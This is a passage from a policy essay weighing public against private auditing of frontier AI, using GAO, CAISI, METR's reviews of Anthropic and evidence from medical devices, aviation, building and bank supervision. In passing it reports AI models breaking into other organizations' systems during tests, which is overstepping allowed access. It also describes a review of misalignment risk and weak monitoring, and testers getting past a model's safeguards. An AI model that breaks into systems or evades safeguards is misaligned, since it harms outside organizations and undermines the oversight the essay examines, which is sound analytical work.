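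That increase would roughly match the GAO's own request, yet the GAO still expects its staff to shrink by about 10%, from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees in fiscal 2025 to 3,210 in fiscal 2027.

The House committee's bill would also have barred the GAO from suing over impoundment unless Congress first passed a resolution. Rosenberg (2026) noted in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that the GAO has so far not sued the administration over impoundment, even though a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may be able to.

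Access to records has suffered more than the budget. GAO leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). They named the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among the least cooperative agencies. Some agencies refused requests on the grounds that the requests came from a committee's senior minority member, currently a Democrat. In one audit of a consumer finance agency, GAO staff had to rely on court filings and press releases.

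OMB has encouraged the resistance. Nextgov's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026) reported that OMB questioned the GAO's authority in guidance to agencies in March. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described two agencies challenging the GAO's authority to investigate.

That audit examined whether six agencies had protected their computer systems from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative. As in an AI audit, the auditors wanted to know who had access to sensitive systems and whether those people followed the rules. After 18 months, the GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reported that the auditors could not determine how much access the DOGE teams had. Two of the six agencies never answered the GAO's request for a list of systems.

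The GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need", and some of these problems are not new, since the Education Department also delayed handing over information under President Biden. But an audit of AI testing would need cooperation from the Commerce Department or from intelligence agencies, which have long been guarded with outside auditors. The GAO's experience suggests that a right of access does little unless Congress is willing to enforce it with subpoenas or budget cuts.

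### Auditing the hacking model's testers

In the running example, the developer might give CAISI its hacking model a month before release. CAISI's testers get past the safeguards in an afternoon and tell the company, which releases the model anyway. The administration does not let CAISI publish its assessments, so customers don't find out that the safeguards failed.

The GAO would probably also learn nothing until criminals used the model or a whistleblower contacted Congress. A committee could then request an audit. GAO staff would ask for CAISI's test logs, its messages to the developer and any earlier drafts of its assessment. They would check whether CAISI had tested the version that customers received and who at Commerce had read the results.

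Commerce would find it harder to refuse a committee chair than a senior member of the minority. If it still refused, the auditors might have to work from the developer's public documents, which would contain no record of the afternoon.

With full cooperation, the GAO might publish its first findings within two months, as it did after the bank failures, but an audit like that of DOGE could take a year and a half. Either way, the model would stay on sale during the audit. The GAO could recommend that CAISI alert Congress whenever a developer ignores a serious finding, and Congress could require this by law before the next model came out.

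If the law let the GAO audit AI developers, the GAO's own team could test a model before release. If the team got past the safeguards in an afternoon, it could tell Congress the same day. The GAO would still need an executive agency or a court to stop the release.

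## The case for keeping AI auditing mostly private

Government testers, oversight boards, commissioned reviews and legislative auditors would all give public bodies a larger role in AI auditing. Two camps, often mistaken for one, oppose this. The first wants private firms and nonprofits to do the auditing under rules that the government approves. The second objects to any requirement that officials approve a model before a company can release it.

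The camps disagree about how far to trust AI companies, so an argument for one can count against the other. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest case for private auditors, warn that letting companies assess themselves has a mixed record in many industries. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies know their own models best and have good commercial reasons to police themselves.

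### Private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues do not want to depend entirely on governments for the skill, capacity and agility that auditing frontier AI requires. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls private auditors more agile than a federal regulator. Neither source measures the difference, but the claim is plausible because a private organization can replace an outdated test, rent more computing power or hire a specialist without waiting for a budget vote or a civil service vacancy.

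Auditors also need ongoing access rather than a few weeks before each release. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automated monitoring of what changes daily. They also want extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse once those assumptions stopped being true. Government bank examiners have similar access, so this kind of audit does not have to be private. But governments outside the EU currently get access to frontier models only when developers agree.

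An auditor with several clients can also compare them. If one developer has found a good way to detect misuse, the auditor can encourage others to adopt something similar.

Supporters of private auditing also worry that if a government tested every frontier model, wrote the standard and could stop a release, it would have great influence over a technology it buys for its own armed forces and police. Spreading the fact-finding among several private auditors would make it harder for one official to hide a finding or invent one.

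A private market could also pressure developers without a government order. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a business that wants to use a model could rely on a shared audit instead of running its own tests, and insurers could use audits to price risks that some of them now refuse to cover. Developers with good audits might win customers from those without.

That pressure is weakest for the risks that worry governments most. A hospital choosing a model cares whether the model gets drug doses right, but has much less reason to pay extra for one that criminals can't use to attack other hospitals.

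Some of the evidence that outside testing works also comes from the public sector. In Brundage and colleagues' example, UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Several of the paper's contributors work for private organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but also have an interest in who gets to do it.

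### How much an audit can guarantee

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell a light check from a thorough investigation.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
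| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at either of the feasible levels could therefore miss lies from a company determined to deceive it. This favors public examiners, who may be no better at spotting the lies but can have legal powers to demand records and punish false answers. A private auditor could have some of the same protection if the law made it an offense to mislead one.

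The paper recommends a large role for government. It proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. Agencies would require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for health and defense. Governments would also settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, help protect good-faith auditors from lawsuits, and help fund the research that the two higher levels need.

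Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing cannot replace regulation, because an audit needs a meaningful standard and developers need strong reasons to meet it. They want nearly every frontier developer to take part, since otherwise careless developers would gain an advantage over careful ones by avoiding the costs. That is an argument for making audits compulsory, as in Illinois, even though the auditors would be private.

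### Against a government gate

Lyons was responding to reports in May 2026 that the White House might require government approval of new AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. He argues that the comparison fails because a drug has a fixed chemical makeup and measurable risks, while a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests in ways that even its developer cannot predict. He concludes that a certificate of safety would give the public false confidence.

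That argument would also rule out a private certificate. It is weaker against a narrower test, such as measuring how long a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards against hacking. A public or private auditor could run that test without calling the model safe.

Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford approval more easily than a startup can, so a licensing scheme could protect them from new rivals. This is a serious objection to a rule that covers every developer, but a weaker one to the Illinois Act and the federal bills, because their revenue thresholds are so high that only large companies would need an audit.

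Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance is mainly concerned about delay. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that officials who fear blame for a bad approval will ask for unnecessary tests. He points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs of one main type in 2025, four fewer than in 2024, although companies were testing many more drugs than before the pandemic. Those figures do not show that the FDA was slow, since many drugs fail in testing and others take years to reach the agency. But delay could do more harm in AI, where a few months is a large part of a model's useful life. Holding back a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from the people trying to fix them.

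Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is more concerned about retaliation. An agency that can block a model could use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes. Londoño thinks the danger is especially great for AI because people use it to create speech. Officials might, for example, cite security to hold up a model when they actually object to its answers about politics.

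In July, after the White House's use of export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for several weeks, Londoño called the official testing program, which is formally voluntary, a "licensing system in disguise". He considers it worse in some respects than the FDA, which has to follow a known procedure and decide on technical grounds. Nobody outside the White House knew what had made Fable too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

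Those complaints concern secret standards, missing reasons and the lack of an appeal, all of which a law could fix. Londoño asks Congress to pass one that sets clear criteria limited to significant risks and places checks on the regulators. He is therefore less opposed to government involvement than Lyons, who would leave most of the work to companies and the courts.

Lyons's best example of self-policing is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public. The company's own tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defenses. No government had ordered it to do so. Lyons expects lawsuits to reinforce such caution and lead to industry standards.

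Anthropic also provides a counterexample, since its reputation and commercial interests were not enough to keep its bioweapon filters running on every platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without those filters. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report, which supports Lyons's view that reputation encourages candor.

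Litigation would work poorly for the largest risks because it begins after the harm, and because a company cannot compensate for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, offers the best evidence of what a private reviewer can do. It has reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, on terms that varied between reviews.

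In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

A second review, published on October 20, dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and thought the report fell far short of ruling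 out misalignment with confidence. They were also unsure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, but the examples that led them to think so appeared only in the internal report, so the public still had to take this important point on trust.

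Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, though it can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026).

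In the first large study from this closer relationship, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, such as computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

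Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

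Even so, METR told the public something new. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the figure was above two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The figure was relevant to a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

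Outside review can also help before the reviewer finds anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of model tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company identified only while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

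### Consent, choice and money

METR was able to do all this because Anthropic gave it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. METR therefore depends on developers' consent, as UK AISI and CAISI do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it rents space in a research center that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from this work.

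METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these reviews, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. That removes the most obvious cause of the false reports in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. But METR still has a reason to please a company whose permission it needs, and Anthropic chooses which groups get access. Anthropic's other evaluators are SecureBio, another specialist group, and Accenture, a large consulting firm.

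The terms of access can also weaken a review. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and relied mostly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores and answers. Anthropic could edit METR's draft of the summary, although METR approved the final text.

METR's record is a partial answer to Gyges, because METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence in public. But it has also agreed every time that the risk was low or very low. That may be correct, or a less friendly reviewer might have reached a harsher judgment. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody independent of both organizations has examined the same evidence and reported on whether METR judged it well.

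Defenders of private auditing have replies to each of these objections. A law can require audits and guarantee access while leaving the work to private groups. Accreditation and standard contracts can make it harder for companies to pick a lenient auditor, and a common fund could pay the fees. A body like the PCAOB could inspect the auditor's files, including evidence the public never sees. These are good replies, but each one adds a public rule or institution, and someone who accepts them all is close to arguing for an oversight board. Without these additions, private auditing depends on the goodwill of the companies being audited.

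Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies seldom make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. An auditor therefore has little to verify and must rely on personal judgment. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can develop proper standards. Public examiners would face the same difficulty, but private review under broad redaction rights could prolong it by keeping the most useful evidence from other researchers.

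### The hacking model under a private auditor

Suppose the developer of the hacking model has invited a nonprofit team on the terms METR now has at Anthropic. The team learns about the model months before release. It reads the internal tests, gets past the safeguards in an afternoon and reports this to the staff who had called them adequate.

A careful company would fix the problem. If this developer planned to release the model without fixing it, the review team could publish its disagreement. The developer would be right to redact the attack method, but it might also redact how long the attack took, arguing that the figure would encourage criminals. The public would then learn that the reviewers disagreed with the developer about the safeguards but could not share some important evidence. Some business customers might wait for a better version, but the developer could still release the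 model and decline to renew the team's access before the next one.

Brundage and colleagues' full scheme would give the finding more weight. An agency that required a satisfactory audit could refuse to buy the model, and an insurer might raise the developer's premiums. If the auditor had approved the safeguards after a careless test, the auditor of auditors could withdraw its accreditation. These measures might not stop the release, because the scheme leaves that to separate regulation. Under the kind of law Londoño wants, the government might be able to intervene, but it would have to apply a published standard and give reasons that the company could challenge.

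Lyons would leave the release decision to the developer. The developer might hold the model back and offer it first to companies that could use it to repair their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If it released the model and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue, but would have to show that the model had contributed to the attack and that the developer had been careless. The internal test results might come out in court, perhaps years later, and other developers could still learn something about safeguards from them.

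## Evidence from other industries on public and private approval

Supporters of private AI auditing expect private firms to be quicker and more flexible, while supporters of government examination expect public employees to catch more problems. Nobody appears to have tested either claim by having both examine the same frontier models, but other industries have used both kinds of examiner for decades. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in nine of them. Other researchers have measured how often examiners passed unsafe products, polluting cars or failing banks.

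Comparisons of public and private examiners are hard to interpret because industries rarely change one thing at a time. Public examiners often apply stricter rules than private ones, and the companies they examine usually can't switch to a rival examiner. Either of these could explain why public examiners catch more problems, even if who pays them makes no difference.

### Medical devices in the United States and Europe

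FDA employees review high-risk medical devices, such as artificial heart valves, before anyone can sell them in the United States. In the European Union, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private organization that a member state authorizes to certify products. Manufacturers pay fees in both systems, but a manufacturer that dislikes the FDA's questions cannot take its application to another agency.

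The standards differ too. The FDA requires evidence that a high-risk device is both safe and effective, which often means a large clinical trial. Notified bodies mainly checked safety in the years researchers have studied most closely.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of the devices that reached the EU first (62 of 232) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that reached the United States first (11 of 77). After adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and time, they estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices that reached the EU first.

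The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2. Manufacturers also decide where to apply first. If they tend to launch early versions of a device in Europe and improved ones in the United States, European devices would have more problems even if the reviewers were equally good.

Differences in reporting could distort the comparison in the other direction. According to ICIJ's *Europe Has A Chance To Force Medical Device Companies*, the FDA monitors every malfunction, injury and death that might involve a device, and received more than 870,000 reports in one year. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) notes that the EU had no public database of recalls. Problems with devices sold only in Europe may therefore have been easier to miss.

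American patients often waited longer than Europeans for devices that both the US and the EU approved. The typical gap was one month for devices that took the FDA's quicker route, which mostly covers devices similar to ones already on sale, and about three years for devices that needed a full new review, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Some of that delay came from companies rather than FDA reviewers, since companies needed time to run the trials and may have chosen to apply later.

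### What European patients gained and lost

Grennan and Town studied both sides of this trade-off for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They collected monthly prices and purchases from many hospitals in the EU and the United States between 2004 and 2013, along with clinical trial results.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
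| Access to stents that reached both markets | 10 months earlier | Later |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 20% of stents sold only in the EU | 85% of FDA-approved stents |
| Average patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |

The extra evidence seems to have mattered to doctors. While a stent already on sale in Europe was in an American trial, European hospitals' use of it rose and became steadier. Stents outside American trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the American trials. They learned almost nothing from their own use of stents, probably because nobody systematically linked each type of stent to what happened to patients.

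The researchers then used hospitals' choices to estimate how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit after subtracting the costs of trials and delay. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from that level. The EU could have increased its net benefit by 3% to 7% by requiring trials at least 16 months longer. The EU also benefited from the stricter American requirements, since European welfare would have fallen by an estimated 6.4% if the United States had lowered them to the EU's level.

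This is good evidence for testing stents more thoroughly, but it does not show that public reviewers are better, because a notified body applying the FDA's standard might have demanded the same trials. Grennan and Town also point out that both regions required stents to be safe, so their data cannot show what happens when safety standards differ.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers considers the case for intensive review compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking devices but less clear for mature devices that change little between versions.

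The private system made it harder for outsiders to check the reviewers. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, could not find out what clinical evidence notified bodies had used to approve 27 heart devices, so they relied on Austrian assessments from around the same time. In an email quoted in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, one notified body described itself as working "on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, an earlier literature review, describes a British team that contacted the makers of 192 devices involved in safety alerts, but only four makers supplied the information it wanted.

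### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, but filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's paperwork and quality controls, and announced its visits in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures.

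The FDA had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent a warning letter about how it made saltwater-filled implants. The letter favors public examiners, but it concerned a different product and does not prove that the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud. A surprise visit by TÜV Rheinland might also have caught the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

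The EU passed stricter rules the same year, and they took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. National and EU officials jointly assess the notified bodies, and expert panels advise on some of the riskiest implants. Manufacturers must also provide more clinical evidence.

The EU tightened the standard and the supervision, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body, so the conflict of interest remains. The reform also caused delays. Too few notified bodies qualified in time to recertify every older device, and the EU extended some deadlines to 2028. Private certification can therefore become a bottleneck too, if demanding new rules take effect before enough firms qualify.

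### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A public agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is responsible for certifying aircraft in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

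The FAA at first delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

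The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually from among the manufacturers' engineers, and they reported to the agency. Under the arrangement that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed them. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve new representatives and barred companies from interfering with their work.

The FAA's own staff also made serious mistakes. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing over the agency's own experts. The FAA, a public body, had final authority throughout, but it no longer knew enough about the aircraft to use that authority well.

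The Boeing 737 MAX alone cannot show how often delegation fails. US airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work during those years. The MAX better supports the narrower claim that a government should not delegate the examination of a new and poorly understood feature to the company that wants it approved.

### Public and private building inspectors

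In June 2017, a fire spread through the cladding on Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, and killed 72 people. Builders in England had long been able to choose between the local council's inspectors and private ones, and the inspector who approved the tower's refurbishment worked for the council.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the council's building control department, although staffed by public employees, had not properly examined the design or the choice of materials. The department therefore bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition.

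The Inquiry thought competition was part of the wider problem. Private inspectors needed to win and keep customers, which conflicted with their duty to the public. The Inquiry saw a similar conflict of interest in councils because they competed with private inspectors for the same work. It also criticized the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certified building products, for failing to manage the tension between attracting customers and assessing their products rigorously.

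The Inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and whether a national authority should take it over. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the report's recommendations, nine of them only in principle, and agreed to set up the panel.

Parliament ended developers' choice of inspector for high-rise housing, and a new Building Safety Regulator took over the work in October 2023. Its target for approving the design of a new building was 12 weeks, but in 2025 many applicants waited more than six months. A public AI examiner could cause similar delays if the government takes over approvals before it has enough specialists, holding up safe projects along with dangerous ones.

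### Competition among emissions testers

The council and private inspectors in England differed in several ways besides competition. The effect of competition is easier to isolate in New York State's vehicle emissions testing, because private stations all applied the same test at state-set prices.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million vehicle tests done at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Most stations also repaired cars, so an owner's future business was worth far more than the test fee of $11 or $27. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

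Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the area and for each car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so an extra competitor turned roughly one in 80 failures into a pass. The first competitor to open near a station had about three times the average effect.

Bennett and colleagues tested other explanations, such as areas with more stations having cleaner cars, or mechanics there learning tricks from one another. Stations that inspected only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded to competition most strongly.

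Competition raised pass rates for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on pass rates for newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on the older cars and only one on the newer ones, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars.

New York also policed the stations, and in 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. This enforcement did not remove the effect of competition, although it may well have reduced it.

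Tightening a standard can also achieve less than expected. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that lowered its legal limit for vehicle emissions. More than half the cars that the new limit should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. Inspectors had enough discretion to weaken the stricter rule.

Neither study compares private stations with government ones. Bennett and colleagues show that private examiners became more lenient when clients could easily leave. This fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported pollution more honestly when factories could no longer hire them.

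### What happened when bank examiners left

In September 1983, a regional body that supervised US savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had to oversee almost 500 institutions in five states.

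*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment. The regulations had not changed, and the move was made for better transport links, not because of the condition of the local institutions. Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and many of those that remained lasted only part of a day.

Institutions in the district increased riskier property lending as a share of their assets by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points compared with institutions elsewhere, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster and relied more on accounting tricks to appear well funded. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other districts sent examiners and supervisors for an intensive six-week inspection.

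Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the lapse in supervision, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. They call this calculation naive, and it is less certain than the change in lending. Two comparisons suggest that the oil bust that hit Texas in the same years does not explain the results. Arkansas, which had little oil, showed the same pattern when they compared it with neighboring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not take on the extra risk.

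The study shows that examination mattered, but not that the examiners had to be public. The supervisors who quit worked for a regional body that was created by Congress and overseen by a federal board, but owned by the institutions it supervised. Many supporters of private AI auditing would welcome the result, because it supports having an outside examiner.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

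Public examiners can also disagree with one another. Many US banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses that rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule was set in advance, banks could not arrange for a lenient examiner when they were in trouble.

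Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about hurting the local economy. Departments with less money and expertise were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

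The state supervisors' association objected to how the research described their work, explaining that when state and federal examiners work together, both determine the rating, and either can issue its own if they disagree (CSBS 2018). It also denied that ratings stay fixed between examinations. The first objection has limited force, because the results hardly changed when the researchers excluded the larger banks that usually had joint examinations.

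Stricter examination also had drawbacks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to get a stricter examiner early in the crisis and remained under closer supervision afterward. These banks admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, about double the normal risk, but regulators closed them about a year sooner and the insurance fund lost less on each one. They also lent less, including to businesses that were fairly likely to repay.

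### Silicon Valley Bank

Correia and colleagues also found that examiners' ratings predicted most bank failures between 2000 and 2023. But identifying a bank's problems does not always prevent its failure. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were slow to recognize how much the bank stood to lose from rising interest rates. When they did find serious weaknesses, they spent months gathering evidence and discussing what to do. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the state regulator closed the bank the next morning. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed a shift in policy after 2018, which had encouraged supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and demand more proof before acting.

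The examiners had strong legal powers but did not use them in time. A faster private examiner might have written a sharper warning, but someone would still have had to act on it.

### Which difference mattered

The four comparisons with the most data vary different things.

| Comparison | Examiner's employer | Who selects the examiner | Standard | Competition for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU and US | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
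| New York stations with more or fewer rivals | Same | Same | Same | Differs |
| State and federal bank examiners | Both public | Same: a fixed schedule | Same rules, applied differently | Little in the short run |
| Savings institutions before and after the move | Same | Same | Same | Same; the amount of examination changed |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of public employment. The medical device studies come closest to the usual argument about public and private examiners, but the two systems differ on every feature compared. The 2.9 figure therefore doesn't prove that governments examine better, because it may reflect the FDA's tougher standard rather than its staff.

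The evidence on competition is much stronger. The New York study holds the standard and the type of employer constant, and examiners still became more lenient when clients could go elsewhere. Grenfell suggests that competition may make public inspectors more lenient too. Banks can also switch supervisors by changing their charter, and critics say this encourages laxity among public agencies. An AI law that let developers choose between a government examiner and several private ones could therefore make all of them more lenient.

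It is hard to separate the effect of choosing an examiner from the effect of paying one. Companies pay fees to the FDA but can't choose another reviewer, whereas Boeing selected and paid the employees who represented the FAA. These cases suggest that a fee does less harm when the company can't use it to reward a lenient examiner, but they are too different to show how much less.

### How far these findings apply to AI

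The finding on competition probably applies to AI, where auditors would have few clients and each contract would be valuable. Having only two or three auditors would not solve the problem, since the first competitor had the largest effect in New York. Developers might find it harder to switch auditors than drivers find it to switch garages, because a new auditor would need time to learn a developer's systems, and this would make threats to leave less credible.

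Tests that are hard to manipulate should also help. Competition had little effect on inspections of newer cars in New York because the rules left mechanics less room to cheat. For AI, a standard could rule out shortcuts such as testing an old version of the model or trying each request only once. But much of a good AI audit consists of judging whether an unusual attack matters or whether managers take a warning seriously, and bank examiners differed most over that kind of judgment.

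The savings and loan study supports examining AI developers continually, since the institutions took more risks within two years of the examiners leaving. Government insurance protected depositors, so they had little reason to withdraw their money from a reckless institution. AI developers take risks for other reasons, though, such as the fear that a competitor will release a better model first.

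The stent results are harder to apply to AI. A delay of 16 months would outlast the useful life of many AI models, so the best length for a test is probably closer to weeks. But the stent estimates are based on the choices of hospitals whose own patients bore the risk. A model that can hack computers mostly endangers outsiders, so the best amount of testing could be more than developers and their customers would want.

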